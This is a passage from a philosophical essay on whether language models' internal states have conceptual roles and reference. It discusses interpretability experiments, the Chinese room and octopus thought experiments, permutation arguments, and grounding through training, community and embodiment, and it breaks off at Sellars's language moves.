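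A role theory requires that the network use a state, because a role consists of effects as well as causes. In the example, *b* has causes but no effects on the rest of the network, so it is more like a quickening pulse than a thought. The state need not have an effect every time, since Block and Harman both include what it would lead to in other circumstances. A feature may have no effect when the text is a weather report and a large effect when it is a question about the weather. But its effect on a researcher's probe doesn't count, because the probe is not part of the network.

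### Words rearranged by a prompt

If a representation's meaning depends on its role, giving a word a new role should change how the network represents it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested this with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, citing Harman and Block as inspiration. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. A program then moved at random between neighboring words, and they gave the model the resulting list of words without the grid. The model had to predict a word that neighbored the list's last word on the grid.

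For each word, the researchers averaged its recent vectors in a given layer, then plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With a long enough list, the plot looked like the grid. When they instead used a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides, the two words were close together in layer 6, as expected from their ordinary meanings, but on opposite sides in layer 26.

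Park and colleagues measured the change with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over all pairs of words i and j that are neighbours on the graph,

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i. Imagine three words in a row, "apple", "car" and "bird", and vectors with a single number. If the numbers are 0, 5 and 1, the energy is 25 + 16, or 41. If they change to 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 2. An energy of zero would mean that all the words had the same vector, which is useless for telling them apart, and the energy never fell that far. It reached its lowest point shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly.

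The result was more complicated when Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a new order. The usual order still appeared in the two strongest directions, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. Yet with enough examples, the model followed the new order well. The prompt had added a role without removing the old one, just as someone can learn a code in which "Monday" stands for a street and still know when Monday is.

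The model could have been copying, since a word's neighbours on the grid also follow it in the list. Park and colleagues calculated how well a model would do if it always succeeded once it had seen a word before. With n words and a list of length l, the chance that a given word has already appeared is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ.

For a ring of 50 words, this gives 0.64 after 50 words. Accuracy from copying should rise fastest at the start, but the model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly.

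This rules out one simple kind of copying, but perhaps not a more elaborate kind. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) reports that Arditi, in a blog post, identified attention heads in the same model that perform induction, meaning that they find earlier occurrences of a word and promote whatever followed them. Arditi argued that the model improves suddenly because these heads gather statistics about which words follow which, and that there is no need to assume the model works out the whole grid. Ransome repeated the findings and extended them to other graphs.

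The plots alone can't show whether the network uses the grid as a map. Heads that mix information from adjacent words could make the vectors of neighbours more alike, and a grid might then appear in the plot even if the network never used it. Park and colleagues found, in a preliminary test, that altering the vectors along the plotted directions affected the predictions. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the rearrangement and found that models often could not use the new representations flexibly. A concept has more than one use, just as someone who has learned a street plan can use it to give directions as well as to name the next street. A structure that helps with one kind of prediction and little else has a much narrower role.

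The new role was also limited because, although "apple" was next to "sand" in the prompt, nothing could be inferred from something being an apple. The experiment shows that context can quickly reorganise a model's vectors, but it doesn't show that the model has acquired a new concept.

### Concepts from descriptions

A reverse dictionary gives the word for a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used this task to study how a model relates concepts. They gave a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 example descriptions paired with their words, then a new description, and recorded the model's answer and the vector it was computed from. The model gave exactly the right word 79.51% of the time with one example and 89.45% of the time with 24.

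In one variation, an example paired the description with a wrong label, such as a capital letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated that label. With more correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word. Examples about other concepts changed its answer, so the model wasn't just looking up the description in the prompt.

Xu and colleagues then compared the patterns of similarity among the vectors under different sets of examples. The correlation with the pattern produced by 120 examples rose from 0.800 with one example to 0.970 with 24. The similarities also correlated at 0.776 with people's ratings of a standard list of word pairs, compared with 0.464 for an older kind of fixed word vector. When the researchers used the vectors to pick the odd one out of three objects, the picks matched people's choices 52.41% of the time. Chance would give 33%, and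 the upper limit, based on how often people agreed with one another, was about 68%. The match was worst where people had relied on colour or texture.

Xu and colleagues say these findings support the claim that a model can learn the right conceptual roles by predicting language. The evidence does not establish this, because most of it concerns which concepts are similar, and similar concepts such as "hot" and "cold" can have opposite consequences. Across dozens of models, those whose patterns were more like Llama 3's also did better on tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.831, but larger and better-trained models might score higher on both measures without one causing the other. They also acknowledge that a model may not use these representations when it generates ordinary text.

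### Removing the structure

In a second study, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model used this structure. They worked with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, which has 80 layers. From about layer 40 onwards, the vectors for different concepts varied along much the same directions from one layer to the next. The researchers isolated these shared directions, which they called a conceptual subspace, and could then split any state into the parts inside and outside it.

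They first ran the model on a good prompt and recorded its states. Then they spoiled the prompt, ran the model again, and replaced only the subspace part of a state with the part they had recorded. They measured recovery on a logarithmic scale:

recovery = [log p(patched) − log p(spoiled)] / [log p(good) − log p(spoiled)],

where each p is the probability of the right word. Suppose that "moon" has a probability of 0.8 with the good prompt, 0.01 with the spoiled one and 0.54 after the replacement. The recovery is log 54 divided by log 80, or 91%, although the probability is only about two-thirds of what it was.

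| What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|
| Spoiled the example descriptions, then restored the subspace part | 90.92% recovery at best, around layer 40 |
| Spoiled the example words, then restored it | 87.81% at best, around layer 40 |
| Spoiled the description in the question, then restored it | 98.15% at best, around layer 42 |
| Removed the subspace part from a normal run | Log-probability of the right word fell by more than 1 in the worst layers |
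| Kept only the subspace part | Almost normal performance, except in the last layers |

A fall of 1 in natural log probability leaves the right word with about 37% of its former probability. This loss is substantial but partial, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the model has other routes to the answer. Removing the subspace also did less damage when the prompt contained more examples. They suggest that the model comes to rely on the subspace more robustly, but this result seems to fit better with the other routes becoming stronger.

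The most interesting test for a role theory tried to shift the model from one concept to another. The researchers took the difference between the states for two concepts, say "sun" and "moon", under one set of examples. They converted it with a rotation worked out from other concepts and added it to the state for "sun" under a second set of examples. This shifted the model's preference strongly towards "moon", nearly as much as a difference taken from the second set did. The relation between the two states therefore had the effect the researchers had predicted, and that effect carried over from one context to another.

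These tests compared the subspace with an equal number of random directions. This is a fairly weak control, because the researchers built the subspace from directions in which the states vary a lot, and random directions would usually capture less of that variation. The method can also miss information that isn't spread across many layers. The tasks were simple, such as naming an object, an opposite or a capital city, and the effects were less clear in smaller models. Within those limits, the study provides evidence that the model uses the structure, which the 2025 study did not.

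### States that are ready to become words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for states that could affect a model's later output, using a tool they developed called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a process changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures a state's causal effect on later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to find the concepts that the model is ready to put into words.

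Suppose a slight increase along some direction raises the score for "rain" by 0.4 in one context, by 0.2 in another and not at all in a third. The average is 0.2, so the lens would associate that direction with "rain". It could do this even in a text where the word never appears. This suits a role theory, because such a theory treats a state's potential effects as part of what the state is.

The researchers call the set of states they found the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places it in a band of layers in the middle of the model. The paper compares it to a global workspace, which in a theory of the brain is a small set of representations available for report, deliberate reasoning and other flexible uses, while most processing is automatic. According to MindBlog, the J-space had all five properties examined in the paper. If the comparison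 is right, the same state would be available for several purposes, not just for triggering words. A person's thought that it is raining has this kind of role, because the person can report it, reason from it or act on it.

However, an average can hide a state's effects. If a state raised the score for "rain" by 0.3 in questions and lowered it by 0.3 in denials, its average effect would be zero. Also, a tool that identifies states by the words they promote is likely to find states that correspond to words, and may miss any whose content takes a paragraph to express.

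Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the paper. They wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation, after several exchanges with one of its authors, and the paper changed partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore expert criticism, not an independent replication of the experiment. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, and concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude, Anthropic's model, has experiences, which is a question a role theorist can leave open.

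### Whether vector transitions are a conceptual role

These experiments show that some states inside language models have systematic causes and effects, but conceptual role theories are about thinking. A person who infers that the pavement is wet does so from another claim, which is their reason for believing it. A network multiplies vectors by tables of weights, and nothing in that operation looks like a premise or a conclusion. A critic could therefore say that the network has functional roles but no conceptual ones.

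Role theories never required sentence-like steps. Block used something like sentences in his example about Felix the cat, but his account depended on the symbols' effects, not on their appearance. Field's thinker moves from one set of degrees of belief to another, which is closer to what a network does than to a proof in logic. A description of a human brain as cells exciting one another wouldn't include premises either, yet we don't conclude that people don't infer. If the critic's argument worked against networks, it would probably work against brains too.

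This answers the objection to vectors as such, but it doesn't show that any particular transition is an inference. Liu and colleagues found that adding a full stop changes a network's predictions without changing what the sentence means. The theorist needs some way to set such effects aside, as Block set aside the effect of happy thoughts on the immune system.

It would help if the vectors kept track of who did what to whom, since inferences depend on it and simply adding up word vectors loses it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks solve this problem by combining each word with its position. In their formula, a structure's representation is

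W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ is the vector for a word, rᵢ is the vector for its position, and W and b rescale and shift the result. The symbol ⊗ means that every number in one vector multiplies every number in the other, which produces a table. If "cats" and "subject" are both (1, 0), and "dogs" and "object" are both (0, 1), then "Cats chase dogs" gives a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), leaving out the verb. "Dogs chase cats" gives rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two sentences get different representations.

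McCoy and colleagues found that this formula closely approximated states in seven language models. When they replaced a network's states with the formula's results, the network's behaviour changed little. They also edited a network's state for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, and the network behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for combinations they had left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence.

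This weakens the claim that vectors have too little structure to take part in anything like inference. But it shows more about how networks represent structure than about how they use it. The tasks also came from arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, where such structure is most likely to matter, so other tasks may rely on it less.

Block's example suggests a more direct test. Researchers could create the state that a model has after reading "Felix is a cat" and check whether it promotes "Felix is an animal" in different settings, then do the same for the other effects that Block listed. The evidence would be stronger if the same states had these effects in answers, plans and explanations, and if unrelated changes to the wording made little difference. The experiments on concepts test parts of this pattern, mainly the links between descriptions and names. They give more support to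 the claim that some vector transitions could form a conceptual role than to the claim that a model's states already have roles as rich as a person's.

### Where the labels come from

When researchers say that a feature represents war, "war" is a label they have chosen. The network contains only numbers and their effects, and would work the same way if they called the feature number 4,012. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that even experts describe AI systems in language that assumes understanding or agency, when whether the systems have either is in dispute. Feature labels can imply the same thing. If researchers call a feature "worry" because it is active on anxious letters, readers may conclude that the model worries, though the feature might only help to predict the words of worried people.

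Feature labels are not arbitrary, because researchers can test them. If the label "war" fits a feature, amplifying that feature should make words related to war more likely, and "gardening" would do badly on the same test. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study, however, language models wrote the labels and test sentences and judged the results. These models learned from human writing, so they may share a bias toward labels that sound natural to people, even when English has no word for what the feature groups together.

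A role theorist can accept that the label comes from the researcher. On her view, the feature's content is its role, and "war" is a perhaps rough translation of that role into English. But a translation can be wrong only if there is something for it to match. "War", "conflict" and "the word that follows 'trade' in news about tariffs" might all predict the business feature's behaviour about equally well, though only the first two are about anything outside the text. More experiments on the network could show that one label fits the feature's causes and effects better than another. Those experiments alone would show that the feature is about wars only if having the right role inside the network is enough to make it so.

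## Whether relations among representations can reach the world

A feature inside a language model might have all the causes and effects we would expect of a thought about war and still not be about any actual wars. Critics of the contextual thesis have argued for this with two thought experiments, the Chinese room and the octopus, and with a point of logic that applies to people as well as machines. Some reply that relations among representations are enough for meaning. Others accept that something more is needed and try to show that language models have it.

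### The room and the octopus

The man in Searle's Chinese room gives sensible replies in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of symbols, and he understands none of them. Searle thought the same was true of any computer running a program. We can set out his argument in three steps:

1. A program handles symbols only by their form, or syntax.
2. Syntax is not enough for meaning.
3. So running a program is not enough for meaning.

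Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, calls step 2 an empirical claim. A conceptual role theorist has a particular reason to doubt it, because Block's account of FELIX IS A CAT describes only what symbols do to one another, yet he offers it as part of an account of their meaning. The story of the room makes step 2 seem obvious mainly because it draws our attention to the man, who is only one part of the system. The same reasoning would deny meaning to people's thoughts, since brain cells respond to signals and not to what the signals mean.

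In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment that is closer to how language models learn. Williams (2025) retells it in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and builds up a vast memory of which signals occur in which contexts. Later it breaks the cable and answers A in B's place. Its answers seem sensible, but it has no way of connecting the signal "coconut" with coconuts.

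In Piantadosi and Hill's description, the octopus would be unable to find a coconut among other objects, despite its skill in using the word. Knowing which words go with "coconut" wouldn't help, because it doesn't know what those words refer to either.

Bender and Koller were asking whether such a system could understand language, but their example also makes it hard to see how the system's inner states could represent coconuts. Williams observes that the example is most persuasive if we assume that a state can be about something only through a causal or informational link to it. Someone who thinks that a state can be about something because of its relations to other representations will not share this assumption.

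### One pattern, many sets of objects

The logical argument doesn't need that assumption. Suppose a system has three states, F, G and H. F always leads to G, G to H, and H back to F. We want to work out what the states stand for from these relations alone.

| | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple traffic light | green | amber | red |
| The same light, with the labels moved along | amber | red | green |
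| Meals | breakfast | lunch | dinner |

Every row fits the same relations. Amber follows green, red follows amber and green follows red, so we can move each label along by one place without changing any relation. Meals fit them too, because lunch follows breakfast, dinner follows lunch and the next breakfast follows dinner.

The example is unusually symmetrical. If the system stays longest in H, and the red light lasts longest, the second row no longer fits. A person's thoughts have far more relations than these three states, so we might expect only one interpretation to fit them all.

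In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised an objection to Bertrand Russell that shows why extra detail doesn't solve the problem. We can choose the relations as well as the objects. Take a coin, a key and a button, and define a relation that holds only from the coin to the key, from the key to the button, and from the button to the coin. These objects now have the same pattern as F, G and H. To match the longer stay in H, we can define a property that only the button has. Any three objects will do, and a larger pattern only requires more objects. So if we know only that some relations in the world match a system's relations, we know little more than how many objects there are.

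One objection is that "comes after" is a real relation, while the one among the coin, the key and the button is just a list. That seems right, but then something has to make the system's transitions stand for the real relation rather than the list. Another transition inside the system wouldn't do this, because it would only add to the pattern.

### Swapping Socrates for a dog

Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1977 to show that a theory's logical structure doesn't fix what its words refer to. Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget later used it against the view that inference gives thoughts their content. Their example, which Kuhn (2024) sets out in *The Content of Inference*, begins with the inference from "Socrates is human" and "humans are mortal" to "Socrates is mortal."

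We can define "human*" to cover Argos, the dog of Odysseus, and every human except Socrates. If the thinker's symbol for Socrates refers to Argos and her symbol for humans refers to humans*, then her three thoughts are that Argos is human*, that humans* are mortal, and that Argos is mortal. All three are still true, and the third still follows from the other two. If we adjust her other symbols to match, we can't tell from her reasoning which set of thoughts she has.

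More swaps can make the two interpretations as different as we like. Mendelovici and Bourget find it implausible that people's thoughts are that indeterminate, so they conclude that inference can't determine content.

Kuhn thinks the argument goes further than they claimed. We can exchange the interpretations of two whole systems of thought, provided both systems concern the same number of objects. Only logical words such as "and" keep their meanings. Degrees of belief don't help, because a thinker who is 90% confident that Socrates is human could equally be interpreted as 90% confident that Argos is human*. Field's definition of conceptual role therefore has the same problem.

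Chalmers avoids this problem by connecting some representations to the world directly and letting inference determine the content of the others. Kuhn replies that only the direct connections then determine content, because we can still swap whatever they leave open. This seems too strong. Suppose direct connections make one state about water and another about glasses. A third state might arise only when both are present, and a fourth when either is. The third and fourth differ in content because they are linked differently to the first two. So even if inference alone cannot connect representations to the world, it can help determine the content of some states once others are connected directly.

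### Content as a set of rules

Kuhn accepts the swapping argument but not the conclusion that inference has no part in content. He attributes that conclusion to the assumption that a thought's content consists in the objects it picks out and the conditions under which it is true. If content instead consists in rules of use, there is nothing to swap. He compares this with intuitionistic type theory, a branch of mathematical logic in which a claim is true if there is a proof of it. To show that a number of some kind exists, a mathematician constructs one by the rules of the theory, without having to match the theory's symbols to anything outside it.

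His main example is a chess computer that improved by playing against itself. It seems to represent aspects of chess because of how its states interact. Someone could attach a converter that lets people play noughts and crosses on it, since chess has more than enough positions to stand for those of the simpler game. Yet it would be odd to say that the state for the queen was now only about noughts and crosses.

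Chess fits this view easily because anything that moves as a queen does can serve as the queen, even a bottle cap. Rain is harder to account for, since nothing becomes rain just by obeying the rules for the word "rain". Kuhn allows for this by extending the rules beyond language to include what counts as evidence for a claim and perhaps the things themselves. That makes the account more plausible, but it also makes content depend on more than relations among representations. He has some sympathy with the idealist conclusion that no fact could lie wholly outside our reasoning and evidence, though he doesn't think his argument requires it.

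### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill also deny that meaning has to start from reference, but they rely on examples from ordinary language. "Justice" and "wit" have no obvious referents. People can reason that a king of San Francisco would live in the Presidio, even though there is no such king. A treaty remains in force after somebody burns the paper. They regard reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not others.

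On this view the octopus is much like people before modern chemistry. They couldn't have identified water by its composition, but they meant something by "water", and later discoveries added to that meaning. The octopus lacks the part of the role of "coconut" that concerns appearance, but it has other parts.

They think a model can learn conceptual roles from text because people's conceptual roles shaped the text. Similarly, astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. On this view, whether a particular model has succeeded depends on how its internal states relate to one another, so the contextual thesis needs no revision.

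However, the examples don't show that a system could have meaning if none of its words referred to anything. One phrase they mention is "aphid-sized accordion". No such thing exists, but we understand the phrase easily because aphids and accordions do. They also say that having the right relations enables someone to determine what a concept refers to, which can't be true if the swapping argument is right. They could give up that claim, but then a model's state could have the meaning of "rain" without being about rain in particular, which is less than most people expect of meaning.

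### Søgaard's six positions

Søgaard distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between words and things. He finds five standard positions on which kind of semantics language models have, and adds a sixth.

| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
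| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure mirrors the world |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, because of causal links to people who use the words |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots trained on human feedback |
| 6 | Yes | Yes, for both internal and external reasons |

He puts Searle, Bender and Koller in the first position and Piantadosi and Hill in the second, the only one that relies on context alone. He himself defends the sixth. He thinks internal structure is a natural explanation of how colour words refer, but that a causal chain better explains how names do.

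Søgaard suspects that people in the first two positions mostly agree. Anyone who denies that models have learned any inferential relations would have to say that the models memorised all their answers. Millière and Buckner compare this idea to "Blockhead", Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in a huge database. Real models can't work like this, because they have limited memories and produce text that wasn't in their training data. The remaining dispute is largely about whether to call the relations they have learned syntax or semantics.

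To argue that language models learn reference, Søgaard relies on the finding that researchers can match the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary, and can match word vectors with vectors from image models. He argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax and inferential relations. But such a match only connects one set of representations with another. Søgaard acknowledges this limit by calling the result weak referential semantics and reserving the strong kind for reference to the world itself.

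He also answers Newman by arguing that researchers can't invent any relation they like between vectors, because they have to use a fixed measure, the cosine. The relations in the model must also be ones that people can recognise, such as distance in time or one thing being a kind of another. This excludes the relation among the coin, the key and the button. But it is the researcher who recognises the relation, and Newman asked what makes the system's own states stand for one relation and not another.

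### When a model uses its map

Williams looks for the answer in how a system uses its internal relations. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. For example, Abdou and colleagues gave text-trained models prompts containing words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive". Words for similar colours tended to produce similar states, and the pattern matched a standard three-dimensional colour chart modestly, but better than chance. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in other models' states that correspond to the dates of events and the locations of landmarks.

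Because such matches are so easy to find, Williams requires that the system exploit the match. Later processing must use the relations among the states, as Mallory proposed, and the match must also help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between states in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between some asteroids, but asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog catches flies.

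Rats seem to meet both conditions. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus is most active when the rat is in a certain place, and cells for neighbouring places strongly excite one another. In several models of how rats plan a route, the brain uses these connections to find a short path to a goal. This works because the connections match the layout of the ground.

There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model asked for the capital of Poland adds a certain vector to its state partway through its computation, which changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector to a state that would have produced "China", the model answered "Beijing". For capital cities, the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

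The second condition is harder to establish, because the statistics of text have much the same structure as the world. The model might be using only a relation between the words "Poland" and "Warsaw", and not the relation between the country and the city. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is then wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write.

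Williams identifies a model's task by what its training rewarded. Training on text alone rewards a likely continuation whether or not it is true. In training on human feedback, people rate answers partly for honesty and helpfulness, so an answer can be rewarded because it is true. A model trained only on text might still represent actual capitals as a step towards predicting text, but its task doesn't show that it does.

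Williams proposes an experiment to test whether relations among a model's representations can reach the world. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's states to match either the real capitals or the most common word pairs, and see which change improves its performance more. In a similar experiment, Chen and colleagues pushed a model's state for a city away from the city's true coordinates, and the model became much worse at naming the country. But they didn't test adjustments based on how often words occur together. They also scored answers by whether they were true. Their models had been trained only to predict text, so on this account they should have measured how probable the answers were.

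This gives an answer to the permutation problem. We could pair the model's states with coins and buttons, but that pairing wouldn't explain why the model gets capitals right. But the answer depends on the model's task and training, which are not relations among its representations.

Its most doubtful step is the claim about human feedback, because people reward what they believe to be true. A rater who hadn't heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw". Williams could reply that raters are usually right, and that this helps explain what the model learned. Frogs similarly snap at small black flying things because most of them have been flies.

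### Causes and selection

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a vector in a model trained only on text could be about dogs or rainstorms. They require that the vector carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and that training kept the vector because carrying that information was useful.

Text can satisfy the first condition because the people who wrote about rainstorms had been out in them, or had read accounts by people who had. People rely on similar chains when they learn about quarks or ancient cities. But Williams notes that people often write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional. The word "rain" in a text is therefore poor evidence that it was raining.

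The second condition allows for mistakes, such as the frog snapping at a bee, because catching flies kept its snapping habit going. In chatbots, training for factual accuracy could also keep states that carry information about the world going.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction may sometimes be enough, especially in narrow domains such as board games. Søgaard lists them under the fifth position, which this suggestion doesn't fit. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a model trained only on lists of moves from the game Othello. From its internal states, researchers could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, work on such models indicates that the encoded positions affect the models' predicted moves. But a list of legal moves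 leaves little doubt about what is on the board, while ordinary prose gives much looser information about the weather.

Søgaard objects to making reference depend on a model's history. Suppose a text-trained model is already so good at conversation that feedback training changes none of its weights. The original model and the resulting chatbot are then identical, but according to the fifth position only the chatbot's words refer. The position also implies that if people copy both models, some of the copies will understand language and others won't, though nobody could find any difference between them.

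Anyone who accepts Putnam's Twin Earth argument already believes that two thinkers can be the same inside yet think about different things, so the result alone may not worry them. They could also say that training that changed nothing didn't select anything, so the chatbot gained nothing from it. Søgaard replies to a similar defence that a tiny change in a single weight would then determine whether a model refers. That consequence is awkward if reference is all or nothing, but less so if it comes in degrees.

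### Reference through a community

Mandelkern and Linzen focus more on the words a model produces than on its internal states. As Lederman and Mahowald summarise their argument in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, people today can refer to Shakespeare because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to him, just as Putnam could refer to elms without being able to recognise one. So whether a model's word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community.

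Lederman and Mahowald show how a model's words could refer even if the model has no beliefs or intentions and doesn't belong to a linguistic community. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier and gets copied, the name "Shakespeare" on the copies still refers to the poet. They call the copied name's meaning derivative because it depends on an original that somebody wrote.

A program that copies single words at random from a biography would also produce names that refer. But if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald think the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, like marks the wind had made in sand. A language model's output, however, depends on whether its training text made sense, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. They argue that this dependence is enough to make a new sentence from the model meaningful as a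 whole.

By the same reasoning, when the octopus sends the word "coconut", the word refers to coconuts even though the octopus couldn't recognise one. Søgaard thinks accounts of this kind are too generous, because a model that had learned only to put a capital letter after a full stop would have the same causal link to human writing as a good model. His objection is stronger against a theory of what models understand than against a theory of what printed words refer to, since nobody supposes that the photocopier understands the biography. But the photocopier also has no inner state about Shakespeare, so we would need a different argument to show that a language model has one.

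### New names

A model can't inherit the reference of a name that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. In a harder case, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it and then describes it using those names. Nobody could have referred to those parts earlier, because they didn't exist.

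Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways in which people could give such names their reference, and find a problem with each:

- **Feedback during training.** Models without this training could probably do the task about as well.
- **The makers' intentions.** Two teams might build the same model for different purposes, and it would be strange if only one team's model could refer.
- **The user's intentions.** A randomly generated prompt might happen to ask for the same thing, and the name would still seem to refer.
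- **The reader's interpretation.** A frog might evolve a croak that sounds like "rain" and make it only on nights before rain. A reader could learn something from the croak, but it wouldn't be an English word.

They find the last of these the most promising, though they think it needs more work. Another option is to say that the model has its own intentions, in the undemanding sense that attributing intentions to it explains its behaviour well. They are also somewhat sympathetic to denying that the new names refer.

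Context may contribute more here than in any of the earlier cases. "Marion Starlight" appears among old words, such as "French Revolution", that already refer to things and together describe Robespierre fairly well. The new name could get its reference from its relations to these words, as in Chalmers's theory. A defender of this idea would still have to explain what makes the name stand for whoever fits the description, if nobody intended it to.

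### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, agree that models depend on human reference but deny that this gives models reference of their own. They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. In the first, a person reads and interprets what others have written, and also has experience of the world. In the second, someone prompts a model and a person interprets its output. The model has no experience of the world at any stage.

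They use this comparison to define when a model's answer is sound. If h is the situation of the person asking, the answer is sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h).

A model's output passes the test only if every claim that people would read in it is one that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" fails. Floridi and colleagues think that such failures are inevitable, because a model can't check its sentences against the world.

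On their account, a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, which is different from learning that Paris is the capital. They reply to Piantadosi and Hill that human conceptual roles depend on bodily experience and on practices in which people are held responsible for what they say, and that a model doesn't acquire either by copying the pattern of those roles. They reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that if a model's states do track the world, they do so only because the people who wrote its training text already tracked it.

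But most people have also learned most of what they know about Paris from others. A woman who has never been there can still refer to it, so second-hand information can be enough for reference. Floridi and colleagues could answer that she has first-hand experience of other things, such as streets and buildings, while a model trained on text has no first-hand experience at all. This difference is real, and Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge it too, but it doesn't show that borrowed reference isn't reference. Comparing the routes can't show this either, because the comparison rests on the assumption that the model's route would need experience.

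### Images and actions

Leading systems in 2026 also train on images and the results of actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence, which train on images, language, information about the robot's own body and records of its movements.

The octopus is not a very good analogy for such a system, because a robot that has learned to fetch coconuts can find one on a beach, which the octopus couldn't do. The permutation problem also becomes less severe, at least for states close to perception and action. If a state arises when a coconut is in view and makes the robot's hand close around it, this causal link to coconuts gives us a reason not to interpret the state as being about a dog or a button. A state for "justice" has no such direct link. Because the reason depends on a causal link, it supports the theories that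 add something to context more than it supports Piantadosi and Hill.

Adding a camera leaves the Chinese room argument largely unaffected, because the man would understand the camera's symbols no better than the others. Floridi and colleagues similarly regard images and sensor readings as more representations for the system to relate to one another. They acknowledge that philosophers still disagree about whether a much richer connection with the world could ever be enough. Like Durt, they need to explain how an eye differs from a camera. They answer that people have experience, but this makes reference depend on consciousness, which many of the other theories deny.

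Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's states to refer to things in the world. A language model that sends written commands to a separately built robot doesn't start referring to new things just because the robot moves around. It would if training had shaped the model's own states because they helped the robot pick up a cup. To find out whether a system's states are about cups, the two philosophers would therefore ask what its training selected for, as well as whether it has a camera.

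## Public use, rules and intentions

A robot that fetches cups might have states about cups, yet nobody could hold it to a promise to bring one. Some philosophers think language requires this kind of accountability. In their version of the contextual thesis, a word gets its meaning from a shared practice in which people use it to get things done and correct one another's mistakes.

### The builders' language

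Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls out a word, and the assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. An assistant who knew only that "slab" stands for a kind of stone wouldn't know whether to fetch the slab, count it or break it. He also has to learn what to do when the builder calls out the word. Wittgenstein called such combinations of words and activities language games, and his other examples include greeting, joking and giving orders.

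The practice also makes mistakes possible, such as an assistant bringing a beam when the builder calls for a slab. Wittgenstein doubted that a purely private sign could have a wrong use. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) recounts Wittgenstein's example of someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation returns. If nobody else could ever check whether it is the same sensation, whatever seems right to the writer counts as right, so "S" has no standard of correct use. This doesn't make a castaway's English meaningless, because an English speaker who landed on her island could still correct it.

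### Moves in a language

In 1954 Wilfrid Sellars compared speaking a language to playing a game with three kinds of move:

- **From perception to language.** A woman sees drops on the window and says, "It's raining."
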